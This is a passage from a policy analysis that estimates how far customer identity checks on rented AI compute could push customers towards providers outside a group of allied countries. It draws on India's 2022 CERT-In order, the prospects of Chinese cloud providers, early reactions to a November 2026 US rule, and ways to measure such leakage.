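The country in the earlier example rents out 75,000 H100-equivalents, which would bring in about $1.6 billion a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. A levy of little more than 0.1% on that revenue would pay for the programme. Hiring ten people who can read both an ownership chart and a cluster's usage records may be harder than funding them, so smaller members could share a team. A government that never tests its providers will have no failures to report, so members should agree on a minimum number of audits and trial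 purchases before they recognise one another's checks.

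## Estimating whether customers will move to non-aligned providers

Inspections can show whether providers inside the group check their customers, but not how many customers have left. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that American rules might push some customers towards countries with looser rules, and cloud companies raise the same objection. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI compute, so an estimate has to start from what a check costs and how much compute is available outside the group.

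Customers could leave for quite different reasons:

- **Restricted customers**, such as a company with a Chinese parent, have to leave, conceal their owners or hope for a licence.
- **Lawful customers who dislike checks** could stay, but may not want the paperwork or may not want to name their owners.
- **Lawful customers in third countries**, such as a Brazilian AI developer, may not mind the check but fear that the US government will cut them off later.

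An identification rule on its own gives only the customers who dislike checks a direct reason to leave. Other customers who leave are reacting to access rules that already exist or that they expect.

Providers can cause leakage too. Heim and Egan worried that American companies would transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners, and an investor could build the next data centre outside the group. Both would take years to show up. Many customers' decisions would also take years to show up, because contracts for large clusters run for one to five years and most customers would wait for theirs to end.

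Leakage counts only the compute that customers replace elsewhere, so it can be smaller than the business providers lose. If a Chinese company gives up 10,000 chips in Malaysia and finds 4,000 elsewhere, the Malaysian provider loses 10,000 chips' worth of business, but leakage is only 4,000 chips. For a government that wants to restrict Chinese access to compute, the loss of the other 6,000 is the rule's intended effect.

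### What a check costs

The figures in this table are illustrative. The $50,000 for a full check is deliberately high, and would pay for several weeks of a lawyer's or analyst's time.

| Rental | Bill | Cost of the check | Added to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for a year | $21.9 million | $50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 H100s for a week | $420,000 | $50,000 | 12% |
| A few chips, full check by hand | $2,000 | $200 | 10% |
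| A few chips, automated light check | $2,000 | $2 | 0.1% |

For the year-long contract, the check adds about half a cent to a price of $2.50 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis found that prices for similar H100 contracts ranged over 60 cents in April 2026. Customers willing to move to another country to save half a cent would already have moved for the larger savings available.

A check that adds 10% to a small customer's costs could well drive them to another provider, since they can open an account elsewhere in minutes. This is a good reason not to trace the ownership of every customer who rents a few chips. A light automated check adds almost no cost, although some people will still object to giving their names.

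The week-long rental is a harder case. Under a capacity limit, renting 1,000 chips triggers a full check however short the rental, and the 12% cost is enough to make a customer look elsewhere. A customer that rents for a week every month could reuse its file and spread the cost over several rentals. Because a customer that needs a large cluster only once can't do this, regulators might allow a shorter check for established companies on short rentals.

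### Delay, refusal and the fear of being cut off

Delaying a customer's access can cost more than the identity check itself. If the provider holds 1,000 H100s idle for two weeks while it checks the customer, it loses $840,000, about 17 times the cost of the check. The provider could rent the chips out by the day in the meantime, but the customer would still be waiting, and an AI company that launches two weeks after its competitor may lose more than $840,000.

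A licence could take much longer, and ninety days of idle chips would cost $5.4 million, a quarter of the year's bill. If two countries apply the same ownership test but one decides in three days and the other in three months, customers have a strong reason to prefer the faster country. A common standard should therefore include a deadline for decisions.

Refusal is the strongest reason for customers to move, since a refused customer has no reason to stay. Unless providers are too cautious, it affects only the customers the rule was meant to exclude. If a provider turned away every company with a 10% Chinese shareholder to be safe, it would send lawful customers to non-aligned providers even though no government had asked it to refuse them.

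Even a small risk of being cut off later can matter more to a customer than the cost of an identity check. Suppose a Brazilian developer would lose $10 million if its provider cut it off halfway through a contract, and thinks there is a 5% chance of this. Its expected loss is $500,000, ten times the cost of the check. The developer might accept a noticeably worse service to avoid that risk.

The fear that customers will move has some basis. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. India had not imposed those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court, but by then Nayara had turned to an Indian email provider. AI chips are much harder than email to replace at short notice.

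Allison and Triolo expected the 2024 American proposal to cause this kind of worry among friendly governments, which might not have understood how Washington chose which accounts to prohibit under its "special measures". Clear grounds for refusal, advance notice and a right of appeal would do more to keep customers who share this worry than a shorter identification form.

### India's 2022 order

The closest thing to a natural experiment is an order that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued in April 2022. It applied to data centres, cloud companies, virtual server providers and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address. They had to keep customers' verified names, addresses and contact details, the purpose of the rental and the customer's "ownership pattern" for at least five years. These requirements are quite close to a full check on compute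 customers, except that they had no minimum size.

Several VPN companies withdrew their servers from India. ExpressVPN announced its withdrawal in early June, Surfshark and NordVPN followed within weeks, and Proton VPN left in September, shortly before the customer-verification duty took effect.

Their users had to do very little. An Indian customer of ExpressVPN, for example, could keep the same subscription and connect to "virtual" Indian servers, which were physically in Singapore and the United Kingdom but gave users an Indian internet address. Companies moved their servers in response to the order, but there seem to be no reliable figures on how many users changed provider or gave up their VPN, so the case provides little evidence about customers' own choices.

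Large cloud companies, which came under the same order, stayed. Amazon opened a second group of Indian data centres, in Hyderabad, in November 2022, and in May 2023 it announced plans to invest $12.7 billion in Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030. The duty to record customers' owners did not stop the country's cloud industry from growing, although Amazon might have invested even more without the order, and India is too big a market to leave readily.

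This difference makes sense because VPN companies sell privacy, so recording customers' names damages their product, and they can replace a few rented servers in a week. Compute providers sell processing power and have their money tied up in buildings and chips. Customers renting 1,000 H100s are more like Amazon's business customers than VPN users, although some people who rent one or two chips may care about anonymity as much as VPN users do.

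The VPN companies could also keep serving India from abroad because the order did little to control users' connections to them. That changed somewhat around the start of 2025, when Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian app stores after the government intervened. For AI compute, the nearest equivalent to the app stores is the supply of chips.

### What Chinese cloud companies can offer

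Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent all have data centres outside China, including in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Latin America. Allison and Triolo note that Chinese cloud companies compete directly with American ones in parts of the developing world. They can also be cheap. In 2024 Alibaba cut some prices for international customers by up to 59%, though this was for ordinary cloud services. None of the three appears to publish how many AI chips it has abroad, and the locations of their data centres are weak evidence of where a customer could rent 1,000 chips.

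A Chinese provider can use American or Chinese chips, but both pose problems. US rules now limit Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips, whether they buy or rent them abroad. Alibaba has warned that the November 2026 rule could affect its plans to build overseas data centres, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba might therefore be unable to get enough Nvidia chips to serve a Brazilian company that switched from Amazon.

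Chinese chips are usable but worse than Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, compared Huawei's Ascend 910C with Nvidia's B200. At 16-bit precision, the B200 is three times as fast, and it moves data to and from memory two and a half times as fast. Based on prices they partly estimated, it also delivers a little over twice as much computation per dollar. Huawei's software is newer than Nvidia's and crashes more often, so Huawei has sent engineers to help large customers move their programs to it. A foreign customer with a few hundred chips might not get that help.

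They also point out that American export controls make Chinese AI chips legally risky to use anywhere in the world. A company that moved to Huawei to avoid American sanctions could therefore expose itself to them.

Supply is probably the tightest limit. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China would produce only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. If American companies produced 20 million H100-equivalents that year, about as many as the whole world bought from 2022 to 2025, 2% would be 400,000. That is less than half of the roughly one million that Chinese companies rent abroad, so China's entire output for the year could not replace those rentals, let alone serve anyone else.

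That estimate is a year old, and Chinese factories are expanding. IFP cited a forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would nearly triple its output of Huawei's AI processors during 2026. Even on Huawei's own schedule, IFP did not expect it to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. A standard that relies on customers having no good Chinese alternative may be able to do so for only a few years.

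The United States could also weaken its own position by exporting chips. In IFP's worst case, it would sell China more H200-class chips than China needed, and Chinese cloud companies could use the surplus to compete for foreign customers. BIS began to allow sales of these chips to China case by case in January 2026. Chinese demand is still well above supply, so a surplus seems a long way off.

Customers who moved to servers in China would still have to identify themselves. China's cybersecurity law requires network companies to verify users' real identities for many services, and Chinese cloud companies require real-name registration from customers using servers in mainland China. Foreign companies must supply their registration documents, and individuals must supply a passport or similar document. Alibaba's data centres in other countries follow local law and the company's own policy, so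 checks there may be lighter. But customers who object to the US government seeing their files would have to consider that China's intelligence law obliges Alibaba to help the Chinese state.

That leaves a fairly small market among lawful customers, mostly governments and companies that trust Beijing more than Washington, or that want a second supplier in case either one cuts them off. They may be more interested in running finished models than in training new ones, since Chinese companies often run models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

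### Small providers and online marketplaces

Customers who want to avoid checks have easier options than Huawei. They can use online marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where many separate owners rent out their machines, or "decentralised" networks, some of which take payment in cryptocurrency. A small provider with a few dozen servers may also ask only for an email address and a working card.

These sellers can supply eight chips in a few minutes, but rarely 1,000 with fast links between them. For a large training run, they are a poor substitute, and the organiser would have to deal with dozens of owners whose machines might go offline at any moment.

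Running finished models is easier to divide among providers. A restricted company could rent one machine with eight H100s from each of 100 owners. It would then have 800 chips, more than the American limit for a data centre, without any single contract triggering a full check.

Marketplaces inside the group would have to follow the common standard, and could add up what each customer rents from different machine owners. The best available way to influence marketplaces outside the group is through suppliers. Most of the machines on these marketplaces contain Nvidia chips, and exporters could refuse to supply owners that rent out large numbers of them without checking customers' identities. This would do little about chips already there or single machines bought second-hand. Some leakage of this kind is unavoidable, but it probably involves only a small amount of compute.

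### The industry's case against US-only rules

Cloud companies argue that if only American providers have to identify their customers, foreign rivals will advertise that they don't. The usual reply is that those rivals need American-designed chips too. Whether this answers the companies' argument depends on which rivals they mean.

Chip shortages make it fairly hard for customers to move to Chinese providers, and the United States can make those shortages worse. Customers can still move to a provider in Germany or Norway that buys Nvidia chips freely. The 2024 US proposal would have required Amazon and Microsoft to identify their customers, but not an independent European AI cloud provider with the same hardware, so a customer could easily have avoided the check by switching. The industry was right about this risk, and a common standard among allied countries is the obvious remedy.

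Allison and Triolo also warn that unilateral rules could hurt American companies by strengthening politicians in the EU and elsewhere who want security certificates and other digital policies that favour domestic cloud companies. The damage would then come from governments rather than from customers choosing a provider with looser rules. The EU's proposed assurance levels for public-sector cloud services, which treat exposure to foreign trade controls as a risk, resemble the policies they described.

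The November 2026 rule partly reversed the industry's complaint, because it binds Norwegian and American providers equally in Norway. Local companies in Southeast Asia now have more reason to complain, since only their American competitors are exempt from the new country licences. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result as a two-tier system in Singapore.

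### Early responses to the November 2026 US rule

The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, and it restricts access as well as requiring due diligence. It therefore gives a first indication of what restricted customers do, but almost no indication of how lawful customers react to being identified.

Chinese companies have looked for replacements at home. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the most detail on Tencent. The company had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (roughly $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money, but none of the three has settled on an amount because they do not yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

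Buying Chinese chips may not replace all the compute that Chinese cloud companies lose. Reuters' sources said domestic factories could not keep up with demand, and three of the sources expected the companies' total AI investment to slow. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

Smaller developers have fewer alternatives. Moonshot AI releases a major model about every six months, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI's next large model is also late, but the delay cannot be attributed entirely to the rule, because American developers have also got better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. These accounts come from unnamed people, and a company might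 exaggerate the harm to get a licence. If they are even roughly right, restricted customers cannot easily replace the compute they lose.

Providers in Southeast Asia are more exposed than their customers' competitors. Many data-centre tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor are Chinese, and the ratings agency S&P expects lower rents, lost customers and extra investment to make it harder for operators there to service their debts, according to Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a property consultant there who says capital "has not fled the market" but investors have become more selective. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. This is one person's guess, and some of that capacity might not have been built anyway, because operators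 sometimes reserve far more electricity than they expect to use.

Providers may find new customers for some of the empty space. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. If a price cut of this size is enough to attract new customers, providers will lose some revenue but not most of it. But four weeks of one price index is weak evidence, and prices may have fallen for other reasons.

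Southeast Asian governments have mostly chosen to cooperate:

- Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres should comply, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports. The ministry later had operators told not to serve Megaspeed and six related companies on the US blacklist, according to Mustaffa.
- Singapore said it was studying the details and exploring how to secure "trusted access" to chips for its own companies.
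- Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, and Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

None of these four governments has publicly offered Chinese customers a refuge. Malaysia would risk a great deal by doing so to keep its Chinese tenants, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States was its largest foreign investor overall. But promises of compliance are easy to make, and none of the four is known to have passed a customer identification law in response.

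China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific measure.

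China has laws that let it punish foreign companies for carrying out other countries' sanctions. If it used them against a provider that refused a Chinese customer in Malaysia, the provider could lose business in China. Providers with large Chinese operations might then leave the AI rental market to those with no business in China to lose. Allies should agree in advance how they would support a provider in that position.

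### How large the group must be

The share of compute outside the group limits leakage, since customers can only move to chips that are available. Suppose that 10% of the compute outside the group is free at any time. If the group covers 70% of the world's rentable AI compute, the free compute outside it is 3% of the total, so at most 4.3% of the group's business (3/70) could move there.

That ceiling rises quickly if outside providers can buy more chips. The last column assumes that these providers double their capacity and use all the new chips to serve customers from the group.

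| Share of rentable compute the group covers | Highest possible leakage with existing capacity | Highest possible leakage if outside capacity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | No limit, as everyone could leave |
| 70% | 4.3% | 47% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The percentages are illustrative, and actual leakage should be well below them because most lawful customers have little reason to move. Based on these figures, covering about 90% should keep leakage small if chip exporters also require large buyers outside the group to check their customers. Without that requirement, even 95% might not be enough after a few years.

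Restricted customers are a harder case because they would compete much more eagerly for the spare compute outside the group. By King's upper estimate, Chinese companies could conceivably rent from a pool of about 9 million H100-equivalents. If the group covered 90% of that pool, the spare compute outside it would be about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a tenth of what Chinese companies now rent abroad. Leakage would be 1% across all customers but could be nearly 10% among those that export controls are meant to stop.

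The United States could cover a large share of the market alone, since five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. But those companies use much of it themselves, and an American-only rule would leave out the neoclouds that a dissatisfied customer would try first. The eight allies on Heim and Egan's list, plus Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, would probably cover around 90% of the market if American providers applied the standard in all their data centres abroad. That figure is a judgement, because nobody publishes rentable compute by country. India and Saudi Arabia would be the most useful additions, since both are building data centres quickly.

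When the purpose is to trace cyber criminals, no realistic group of countries is large enough to keep leakage low, because ordinary servers are available almost everywhere. The aim should instead be to make attackers' work harder.

### Data that would show leakage

To tell whether customers leave after the rule starts, governments need figures from before it. Heim and Egan's proposal for six-monthly reports on rented compute by region would provide most of these. The reports should also include prices and break down customers by size and by where their ultimate parent company is headquartered.

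A fall in rentals inside the group can overstate leakage to outside providers, because some customers may have bought their own chips or cancelled their projects. Suppose large customers rented 1 million H100-equivalents inside the group before the rule, and those who left had been renting 60,000. If they replaced 20,000 with rentals from outside providers and 25,000 with their own chips inside the group, and cancelled the projects that used the other 15,000, leakage would be 2%, not 6%. Providers could ask departing customers where they were going and why, although a customer with something to hide would not answer honestly.

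Prices would help analysts detect moves that customers conceal. If an H100 cost $2.50 an hour in Japan and $3.50 in a country without identity checks, with similar power costs and contract terms, some customers would be paying an extra dollar an hour to avoid the rules. Chinese cloud companies' filings could show whether their overseas revenue was growing unusually fast, and chip exporters' records could show whether orders from a country outside the group had suddenly jumped.

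The clearest test would compare customers just above the threshold for full checks with those just below it. If customers renting 110 H100s left at twice the rate of those renting 90 after the rule began, but not before, the check would be the likely cause. Regulators would have to identify customers who cut their orders from 110 to 90 to avoid the check, so that they weren't counted as departures. Countries will also adopt the standard at different times, which allows a second test. If Japan adopted it a year before South Korea, a rise in Korean rentals by companies that had just left Japanese providers would be direct evidence that customers move to avoid checks. The two governments would only need to keep compatible records.
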